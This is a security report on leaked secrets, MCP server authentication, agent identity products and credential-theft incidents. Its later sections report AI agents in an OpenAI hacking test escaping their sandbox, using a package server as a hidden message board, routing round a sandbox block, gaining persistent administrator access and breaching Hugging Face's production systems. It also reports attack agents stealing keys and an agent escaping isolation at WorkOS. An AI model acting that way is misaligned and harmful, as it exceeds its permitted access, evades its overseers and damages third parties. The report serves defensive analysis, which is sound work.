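GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked credentials, scans new public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets (keys, passwords and other credentials written directly into files) there in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. The number of published code changes rose faster, by 43 percent, so the increase comes from more code rather than more carelessness.

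The total includes some secrets that no longer worked and many others that GitGuardian cannot check automatically. For example, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8 percent) worked.

How long leaked secrets keep working is a better measure of rotation. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked. A year earlier the share was nearly 70 percent, so at most about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working during 2025. At that rate, half of the secrets that still worked in January 2026 would keep working for more than seven years.

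GitGuardian's data is strong evidence because it measures what happened to leaked keys, not what their owners claim to do. GitGuardian emails people who publish secrets, so many owners probably had a warning. But the sample leaves out keys and tokens that were replaced or expired before GitGuardian first checked them. The data therefore shows that leaked long-lived keys often stay valid for years, not that 64 percent of all companies fail to rotate their keys. GitGuardian estimates that about 10 percent of valid secrets give access to little of value.

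Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* describes a test in which GitGuardian's researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated repository. An attack agent with no special tool for finding secrets found eight of them in every run where it investigated. One of the eight was a key that the developer had removed in the next change, but deleting a key from the code leaves it in the repository's history.

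*Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced working API credentials through nine snapshots of an archive of public web pages and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average, and some for as long as 60. Only about 10 percent disappeared in the first month. Cloud credentials tended to disappear sooner than those for services such as Slack.

AI coding tools have contributed to the leaks. Across 2025, GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 percent of the public code changes that named Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5 percent of all changes. The 3.2 percent figure is the most quoted but is already out of date, because the rate peaked in August and had fallen to roughly the human level by December.

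Public code is also a poor guide to what companies' private code contains. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. It can scan internal repositories only if a company gives it access, so the 32.2 percent figure probably describes its customers, who may differ from other companies. Even a scan of all internal code would miss some leaks, because 28 percent of the incidents in 2025 occurred entirely in chat, ticketing and document tools.

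### Public MCP servers

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected server listings from 17 online marketplaces, removed the duplicates and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. That is 7.5 times the 177,436 that Surapani and colleagues cite, mainly because Tang and colleagues examined more servers. About 85 percent of the extracted tools serve fields other than software development, such as finance and healthcare.

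A published tool may have no users, so *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the study behind the smaller count, relies on downloads as a rough measure of use. Quality also varies between tools that do the same job. In 60 percent of the groups of similar tools that Tang and colleagues compared, some projects were actively maintained and others were not.

Studies of how MCP servers handle credentials have used very different samples. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, used a language model to read the descriptions of 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 30 percent of the repositories the project downloaded contained no real server. The model could not determine the credential type for 26.4 percent of servers. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells security software for machine credentials.

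In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted 28,715 candidates from search engines that index internet-connected machines and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. About 41 percent of the confirmed servers let anyone use their tools without authentication.

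Two smaller studies also examined live servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for security flaws. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers 179 addresses from two public registries.

| Study | Sample | Static keys | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Open-source servers on GitHub | About 53% | About 8.5% |
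| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Not reported | 8.2% |
| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | 179 addresses from public registries | Not reported | 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different connections. Skverer looked mainly at the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues looked at what an agent must present to the server. A server for the accounting company's repository could require OAuth from the coding agent and still hold a repository key that never expires.

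The sample of 414 also probably under-represents servers that required a login, because Padilla's software could test a server's tools only if it could reach them. The study of public registries points to the same difficulty, since 82.9 percent of the servers its researchers could reach were closed to automated security analysis. It also found that OAuth use depended strongly on the hosting platform. A platform that turns on authentication for every server protects the servers of developers who would not have set it up themselves.

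Many of the unprotected servers probably matter little. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues picked at random to inspect were tests or demonstrations, and 41.6 percent of the servers Padilla confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. But Zhou and colleagues also found a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to its MCP server could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

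Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register with a token issuer without an administrator's help. The researchers could test only servers that allowed this, and they had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls. Better-protected servers may have fewer flaws.

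None of these scans covers servers reachable only inside a company's network, so they can't show how a typical company runs its own agents.

### What identity products offer

Companies can already buy separate identities and short-lived credentials for their agents. Microsoft Entra gives agents their own identities and risk levels. According to Otsuka and colleagues, HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for secrets, has added built-in support for SPIFFE.

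Okta, which sells login and identity software, offers a register of agents, a vault that automatically replaces stored credentials and a "universal logout". Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* describes the logout as instantly revoking an agent's sessions and tokens in every connected system. This depends on how each system checks tokens, because one that checks them offline may still accept a revoked token.

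Automatic rotation can also be infrequent. For agents that handle payments, Okta recommends replacing the credentials in the vault every 30 to 90 days. The vault makes theft less likely, but a thief who copied a credential at a random moment could use it for 15 to 45 days on average, unless someone revoked it.

Some products for agents still accept permanent keys. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, could use an API key. An administrator creates a long-lived key in the outside service and uploads it to Microsoft, and Copilot sends it with every request to that service. A company could therefore carefully manage its agents' identities in Entra while one of its AI tools relied on a key that nobody replaces.

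Otsuka and colleagues found no single product that covers an agent's identity from creation through authorization to behaviour monitoring. Combining products from several vendors is difficult because the products reviewed use incompatible credential formats and different delegation rules.

### Surveys of companies

The most specific survey on monitoring comes from Material Security, which sells software that monitors OAuth grants. A grant is a lasting approval, like the one the head of support gave the support agent. Material reports in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that 80 percent of security leaders call unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk. Yet 45 percent of organisations do nothing to monitor grants at scale, and another 33 percent rely on manual methods such as spreadsheets.

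The article doesn't give the number of respondents, how Material chose them or what it asked. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, sampling error alone would put the true share that does nothing between about 35 and 55 percent. "At scale" is also vague, so a small company that checks its ten connected programs by hand might answer that it does nothing at scale, even though it knows what they can reach.

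Other surveys suggest similar gaps, and most of the figures also come through companies with something to sell:

| Finding | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities | Otsuka and colleagues, citing an industry survey |
| 91% of organisations run AI agents | Okta, citing its own research |
| 54% of organisations can see exactly what their agents do | Okta, citing *The Times* |
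| 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived credentials | Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security* |

Kolhe works on Okta's products for AI agents. Okta claims that the 46 percent of organisations that can't see exactly what their agents do are "employing rogue actors", but poor logs aren't evidence that an agent has misbehaved. An organisation may also have a formal process for revoking credentials without following it.

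Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing, and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace, limit and challenge an agent's actions from start to finish. The review covers published descriptions, so it can't show what share of companies has achieved this privately. The finding does make it less likely that the gaps are only a product of vendors' surveys.

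### Why counts of machine identities vary

Vendors often report how many machine identities a company has for each employee. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found a ratio of 144 to 1. Kolhe applies the same ratio first to machine identities in general and later only to "some enterprises".

Such ratios depend mostly on what the vendor counts. Suppose the accounting company has 20 employees and its two agents run around the clock:

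| What counts as an identity | Number | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 0.1 |
| Credentials that exist at one moment | 10 | 0.5 |
| Access tokens issued in a year | 35,040 | 1,752 |

The last row assumes four access tokens that the company replaces every hour. A vendor could also count running copies of a program, and Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. The result also depends on which customers are in the sample, since a cloud software company runs far more programs per employee than a law firm.

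A high ratio does not necessarily indicate danger. If the accounting company replaced its permanent repository key with hourly tokens, the count of issued tokens would rise by thousands a year, but a stolen credential would be less useful. Surveys would be more informative if they reported how many credentials never expire, what each one can reach and whether it has an owner.

### What official guidance asks for

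Government agencies have begun to publish advice on agent identity, but much of it is still preliminary:

| Guidance | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on protecting tokens, by Galluzzo and Regenscheid | Draft, 2025 | Access tokens should generally last no more than one hour |
| NIST paper on agent identity | Concept paper | Five areas of work, without instructions for implementing them |
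| Guidance on agents from CISA and five partner agencies | Released in May 2026 | A distinct identity for each agent and continuous logging |
| Singapore's addendum on securing AI agents | Issued in October 2025 | Controls for authentication and against agents with false identities |
| Singapore's governance framework for AI agents | Issued in January 2026 | Four areas of governance |

The entries for the NIST concept paper and the two Singapore documents are based on an April 2026 review by Otsuka and colleagues. They also mention a US initiative on standards for AI agents, begun in February, but found no federal law on AI identity. They consider the concept paper's direction sound, although an engineer could not derive specific settings from it.

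Common practice falls well short of even the simpler advice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which most organisations don't treat agents as separate identities, and Zhou and colleagues found that 29 percent of the live servers they identified use static tokens or keys. NIST's one-hour limit doesn't directly cover every such key, so a company could follow it for its OAuth tokens and still have permanent credentials elsewhere.

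### Why companies keep old keys

The security research firm Trail of Bits reports in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that many services behind MCP tools don't support OAuth, so users have to give the MCP server a long-term API key. This key often ends up in a configuration file. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular MCP servers tell users to write keys directly into such files.

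Permanent keys also need less work at first. A developer can create one in a few minutes, and it keeps working until someone revokes it. The work comes later, when the company wants to replace the key and doesn't know which programs use it. According to GitGuardian, teams copy keys into build systems, repositories and container images, and share them with other teams and suppliers. In data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

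Several versions of the same system may also use the same credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) examines web applications whose build process copies credentials into the finished program. In several cases, the researchers found the same credentials in the live application and in its test versions, which usually have weaker protection. If the company changes the credentials only in the live application, the old ones can keep working in the test versions. If the build process stays the same, it will also copy the new credentials into the next release, where anyone can find them.

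Teams have reason to fear that rotating a secret will cause an outage. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) finds that practitioners recommend short-lived secrets but warn that mistakes in replacing them can cause failures. It cites a 14-hour outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2021, which followed an error in rotating an authentication secret. GitGuardian argues that many teams leave a leaked key alone because that is the only choice that won't break anything immediately. It gives no figures for how often this is the reason, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that old keys still work.

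In the survey and interviews for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), some developers did not feel responsible for leaked secrets, and the researchers found no comprehensive guidance on what to do after a leak. Agents are likely to make it less clear who owns a key, because one person may create it, another may connect it to an agent, and the agent may keep using it after both have left.

Outside warnings about leaked keys don't always help. In 2025 GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations. Fewer than 10 percent responded. All the affected certificates stopped being valid only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them.

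## Incidents in which outsiders used valid credentials

Attackers look for old keys that still work, and several companies have described break-ins that began when a service accepted one from someone who had no right to use it. Nobody can rerun these attacks with better defences, so any claim about what would have stopped them is an inference from how each defence works.

### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift turns conversations with visitors into sales leads in each company's account with Salesforce, a widely used service for customer records. Drift needs lasting access to these accounts, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for them. Customers could also connect Drift to email and other services, each with its own tokens.

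Intruders stole these tokens in bulk. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that Salesloft confirmed the intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they also took refresh tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of the data theft. From 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, the thieves exported large volumes of data, including user lists and support cases, from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number that lost data may be lower.

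The researchers concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain credentials because customers sometimes include a password or key when they describe a problem. The accounting company's support mailbox could contain them too.

On 20 August, 12 days after the exports began, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue that day. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, so a company that used Drift only with its email had no obvious reason to act.

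### Why revoking the Salesforce tokens was not enough

The thieves had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens, 19 days after the thieves had used them. The last column of the table is inferred from the dates of the revocations:

| Date in 2025 | Event | What the thieves could probably still use |
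|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Exports from Salesforce begin | All the stolen tokens |
| 9 August | The thieves read email in some Google Workspace accounts | All the stolen tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens | Tokens for other services, and keys found in the exported data |
| 28 August | Google revokes the Drift email tokens, and Salesforce blocks Drift from its products, including Slack | Any other tokens and keys that their owners had not replaced |

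Drift had a separate approval for each service, and each service accepted tokens from its own issuer, so Salesforce could cancel the tokens for Salesforce accounts but not those Google had issued for email. Krebs on Security reports that the thieves also took valid tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Amazon's storage service, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Revoking all of Drift's tokens would not have disabled any cloud keys that customers had pasted into support cases. A thief who had exported such a case could use the key until its owner replaced it. Google therefore told Drift's customers to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised, search their records for exposed keys and replace any they found. Each customer had to do this separately for every service it had connected.

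A shared system for security messages might have sped this up, but only if Salesloft had connected to each service in advance and knew which tokens the thieves had taken.

### What might have limited the Salesloft theft

Shorter-lived access tokens alone would probably have made little difference. A thief with a usable refresh token could have kept renewing access throughout the 11-day campaign, and exporting any one company's data may have taken much less time than that.

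Single-use refresh tokens might have helped more. After the intruders used a stolen token, Drift's next attempt to refresh with the same token would have triggered reuse detection and cut off both parties. Salesloft would then have seen many customers' connections fail at about the same time. But if the intruders could still read Salesloft's stored tokens, they could have copied each replacement.

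Narrower scope would probably have reduced the damage considerably. A chatbot that creates sales leads has little obvious need to export thousands of support cases, which were a likely source of further keys. The email theft provides some evidence that limits work. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves could reach only the accounts that each company had specifically connected to Drift.

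The theft left several signs that monitoring could have detected. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and Google also listed unusual program names among the warning signs. Drift's normal traffic presumably came from Salesloft's own servers, so an alert for an unfamiliar address or a very large export could have exposed the theft on the first day. The thieves deleted the records of their export jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs.

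Companies may still have missed the theft because it required no extra permissions. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, cited by Krebs on Security, says that attacks with legitimate tokens often go undetected because the attacker stays within the access already granted. A detector that looks mainly for refused requests would have found few such attacks.

### An agent that stole data in five minutes

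In the Salesloft case, thieves stole an AI product's credentials, and a year later attackers were using AI agents to find and use other people's credentials.

Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a company's defences. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the developer published ARTEX in July 2026 and that attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer later withdrew the code, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies.

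Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the login secrets of OAuth applications. A Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian gives the fullest account of the fastest case. An agent found an application's client secret in public code and used it to sign in to Microsoft Entra as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and other secrets. Some of its first requests to the vault failed for a technical reason, and it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

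A client secret is a long-lived credential, like the coding agent's login secret at the accounting company. Anyone who holds it can keep requesting access tokens, so shortening the lifetime of those tokens would not have stopped this theft.

The five minutes are counted from the start of the search. The secret may already have been public for hours or years by then, so the owner may have had much longer than five minutes to revoke it. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) also stresses that this was one observed case, not an average.

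Reports differ on whether the agent in this case was running ARTEX. Help Net Security says the theft was part of an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The difference affects estimates of how dangerous ARTEX is, but has little effect on the choice of defence, because any program could have used the secret.

### Which defences could act in time

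The most direct remedy is to avoid using secrets that can leak. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, its form of workload identity, wherever a service supports them. For other applications, Microsoft recommends replacing secrets and limiting how long they last. Monthly replacement would have stopped the agent if the leaked secret was from an earlier month, but not if it was still current.

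Access rules could have reduced the damage even after a successful login. An application that doesn't need the key vault should not be able to read it. Help Net Security reports that agents in these campaigns took vault secrets, storage keys and AI service keys. As in the Salesloft case, one stolen credential led to others, and revoking the first would not have invalidated the rest.

The intrusion left very little time for monitoring. Elastic's rule for stolen sessions runs every five minutes, so a similar rule might have raised an alert only as the data was leaving. An analyst would then have needed more time to read the alert and revoke the secret. To act in time, the company would have needed software that blocked the application automatically, or a check on each request to the vault.

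Microsoft and GitGuardian suggest looking for a single source that signs in as several applications, or an application that requests tokens for several Azure services within a short time. Blocking particular network addresses is less useful because the attackers' agents change how they appear to the services they contact.

Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an Amazon decoy that posed as an MCP server and offered fake cloud credentials. An agent tested the credentials within ten seconds of finding them and carried out 94 actions in less than 13 minutes. At that speed, even a five-minute token lifetime would stop very few thefts. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agent was acting on its own.

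Amazon also found that half of its new AI decoys received their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier. A company that connects an AI service to the internet and plans to secure it the next day may therefore be too late.

### Amazon's decoys and the stolen model keys

Amazon's decoys also exposed a campaign in which agents stole API keys for language models. The agents looked for AI applications that were open to the internet, extracted the keys stored there, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran their agents, which then searched for more keys.

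Some of the targets were gateways, which connect applications to several AI companies' models. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that a gateway may store keys for all of those companies, so one break-in can expose several accounts.

Amazon learned about the campaign because the agents contacted decoys that imitated language model services. The requests included records of the agents' tasks, so Amazon received the attackers' instructions, targets and reported findings.

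The records show the agents' instructions and reports, but not how much the agents stole. They list hundreds of targets, and Amazon could not verify every result. The length of the campaign is also uncertain. Cybernews reports that it began on 3 October 2026 and that Amazon's decoys disrupted it on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* instead gives those dates as the period in which the decoys captured records. If so, the attackers may have started earlier and continued afterwards.

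Short-lived keys would probably have helped more here than in Microsoft's case. The attackers were collecting keys for later use, and keys that expired after an hour would soon have been useless to them. They would have had to return to each application for new keys or keep their access to it. A spending limit on each key would have made it less valuable to the attackers without interrupting normal work.

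The decoys revealed the attackers' methods but did not protect the applications that held the keys. Amazon notified customers who might be affected, but they still had to find out whether anyone had used their keys. They could have found out sooner with an alert for sudden spending or an unfamiliar address.

### Keys that outlived their purpose

Microsoft may have failed to replace stolen credentials after a known theft. In mid-May 2026, attackers used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated build system on GitHub to publish malicious software packages. In June, attackers compromised 73 Microsoft code repositories. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that the same group appeared to have reused the stolen credentials, which Microsoft seemed never to have rotated. Microsoft has not confirmed this explanation.

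If the explanation is correct, this is the clearest example of a failure that rotation would have prevented. The first attack had shown that someone held the secrets, and replacing them would have made the stolen copies useless. Secrets with shorter lifetimes could have had the same effect without anyone having to remember to replace them. Neither measure would have removed any other access the attackers might have had.

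Unused keys are a simpler problem because they can expire without interrupting anyone's work. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case linked to Barracuda, a security company, in which attackers started with a cloud key nobody was using, moved from one system to another, and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected them. The usual fear of causing an outage would not have been a reason to keep that key. The account is second-hand and gives few details.

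METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also had a model key stolen, and the thief misused it for about three weeks. A key that expired daily would probably have limited the misuse to a day at most, if the thief could not get the next one. Daily expiry would help less against faster attacks. Google has reported a mass theft of credentials that took less than six hours, and Help Net Security cites another Google case in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

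### Valid credentials without limits

Cloudflare, a network and security provider, investigated the theft of an API token that had almost no restrictions. According to Columbus Post, attackers obtained the token, which covered a whole account, from a compromised build system. It worked from any network address and had no limit on the number of requests. Investigators counted about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm whether those requests returned any data.

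At that rate, a thief with a new ten-minute token could still have made about 67 requests. A limit of five database copies an hour would have stopped almost all of them, whatever the token's lifetime. Restricting the token to the build system's address would also have helped, unless the attackers sent their requests through the compromised build system.

WorkOS, which sells login software, had a similar problem with an internal sales application. A researcher was using ARTEX to test AI agents when one of them escaped its isolated environment and reached the application over the internet. The application accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. Nothing limited how much data the agent could extract, and WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the activity.

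The researcher told WorkOS what had happened and deleted the data. WorkOS has since blocked internet access to its internal tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. Routine rotation would not have prevented the breach if the new credential had been as easy to guess. Blocking outside access would have stopped the agent, and a limit on bulk downloads would have reduced what it took.

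### Agents are fast but often noisy

Attackers' agents often leave more evidence than a careful person would. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried common passwords on many Microsoft 365 accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins in one such attack, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The group still went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

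A rule that counts failed logins should easily detect this kind of attack. It would have missed the agent in the five-minute case, because that agent had a valid secret and did not need to guess. The agent's failed requests to the key vault might have triggered a different rule, but only if the company monitored the vault as well as logins.

Microsoft says that ARTEX does not try to hide by default and that its rapid, varied requests stand out in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about agentic attack tools in general, but warned that developers may build quieter ones. Google's researchers expect stealthier autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Help Net Security.

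### What published incidents leave out

Companies disclose breaches much more often than attacks that their defences stopped. If a thief copies a token that has already expired, or an access rule refuses the thief's first request, there is usually no breach to report. Long-lived credentials may be prominent in these cases because short lifetimes work well, or because most companies still use long-lived keys. Without a count of thefts that didn't lead to a breach, these incidents cannot show how much any defence reduces the risk.

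Thefts that nobody noticed are missing too, which makes monitoring look better than it is. WorkOS might never have published its case if the researcher had kept quiet. Many accounts also come from security vendors, which mostly see their own customers and the attacks their products can detect.

The number of reports can also exceed the number of incidents. Cybernews notes that the FBI's November 2026 alert on ARTEX summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new attacks. Victim counts also vary. Help Net Security reports that the group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches in the same 11-day campaign.

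The table compares the cases. A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

| Case | Credential and its reach | How long attackers used it | Who noticed or reported it | What would probably have helped most (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | OAuth and refresh tokens for Salesforce, email and other services | At least 11 days at Salesforce | Salesloft announced it; Google found the email theft | Narrower access to records and alerts for large exports |
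| Microsoft's five-minute case | Long-lived client secret that opened a key vault | Data theft began within five minutes of the search | Microsoft | Managed identity and no unnecessary vault access |
| Amazon's model-key campaign | API keys for language models | Amazon saw activity for about a month | Amazon's decoys | Short-lived keys and spending limits |
| Microsoft's repositories | Secrets from an automated build system | Attacks in May and June 2026 | Outside security researchers | Replacing the secrets after the first attack |
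| Barracuda | Unused cloud key that led to about ten accounts | 44 hours before detection | – | Removing unused keys |
| METR | Key for an AI model | About three weeks | – | Expiry and alerts for unusual use |
| Cloudflare's case | API token for a whole account | About 400 requests in one hour | Cloudflare investigated it | Limits on requests and network addresses |
| WorkOS | Predictable credential for an internal sales application | – | The researcher whose agent broke in | No internet access and limits on bulk downloads |

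## Incidents in which agents crossed system boundaries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents were trying to solve hacking exercises and went looking for the answers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times for most of the important steps, so readers can trace which credentials the agents used, which alerts they triggered and how staff responded. The agents were attempting exercises from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended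 to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

### One credential for many agents

The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an Artifactory package server inside its research environment. By design, many workloads used the same credential to reach it.

In May, an agent on a training task needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents shared a credential that let them write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. A credential that only allowed downloads might have prevented this. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent wrote each note.

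The message board made every later theft worse because an agent that found a credential could post it for agents in other tests, including tests that had not started yet.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a flaw in how the server refreshed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. They then created two administrator accounts, which would let them keep their access after the token expired.

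### Alerts before the break-in

The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The detector had worked and the responders had found the right cause, but the agents were allowed to continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, so staff may have dismissed a real warning as harmless. There had also been an earlier warning around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

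The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days and used the package server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders found the unauthorised accounts while restoring the server on 5 July. This time they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day they had also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed method of refreshing tokens and put a rebuilt server online.

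This response dealt with both the administrator tokens and their source. It had some effect, as agents tried to become administrators again on 9 July and failed. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server went online, agents used it to reach the internet by another route. That afternoon they started a new message board, writing messages as folder names. When the sandbox refused one agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, the agent went through the package server instead. The rebuilt server also issued access tokens that required no login and lasted a year, whereas Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a limit of one hour.

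### From leaked tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

Once the agents were online, they found credentials that people had published by accident. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, and posted them on the message board. Agents had already found a leaked login for another hosting service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and were using that account to store attack files and stolen credentials.

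A user token normally gives access only to what that user can reach. The agents got further by combining the tokens with flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. On 11 July, Hugging Face's own machines revealed production credentials to them, and each of these led to others:

| Credential | How the agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package-server credential | OpenAI supplied it | A message board and, through a flaw, administrator access |
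| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | They found them in a public dataset | Permission to upload and change data as those users |
| Hugging Face production credentials | They extracted them from data-processing machines | Access to cloud storage and internal systems |
| Connector secret | They read it with a compromised machine's own token | A list of about 54 clusters and administrator-level access to at least one |
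| Key for the private company network | They read it from Hugging Face's stored secrets | A way around network protection for source code |

The connector secret belonged to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run its programs. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent controlling a data-processing machine used that machine's token to read the secret. In a second cluster, agents also started a program with full access to its host machine. According to OpenAI, the agents began by running code on one machine and gained administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

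Rotating the connector secret frequently would probably have made little difference, since the agent could read whichever version was current. Narrower permissions look more useful. A machine that processes datasets has no obvious need for a secret that opens the access-management tool, and a separate secret for each cluster would have exposed fewer clusters at once.

### How Hugging Face noticed

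Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. The system flagged the attack after connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone.

The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the total down by day:

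| Day in July 2026 | Actions by the agents |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

About two-thirds of the actions took place at the weekend. Some, especially in the first two days, were on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face could not have seen them at the time.

Hugging Face said in its post on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means on Monday or later. By then the agents had finished most of their work. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that responders did not always see serious alerts promptly before the change, though the post does not give the length of the delay.

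Hugging Face investigated by giving the agents' log to its own analysis agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Companies that plan to investigate incidents with a language model should therefore check beforehand that the model will process such logs.

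This is one of the few public cases in which language-model monitoring caught a real attack by agents. But Hugging Face doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises, so its performance can't be compared with the error rates from controlled tests.

### Why revocation failed once agents had a signing key

On 13 July, agents ran their own code inside OpenAI's package server and copied its signing key. They used the key to make an administrator token, which the server accepted. Half an hour later they were using such a token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

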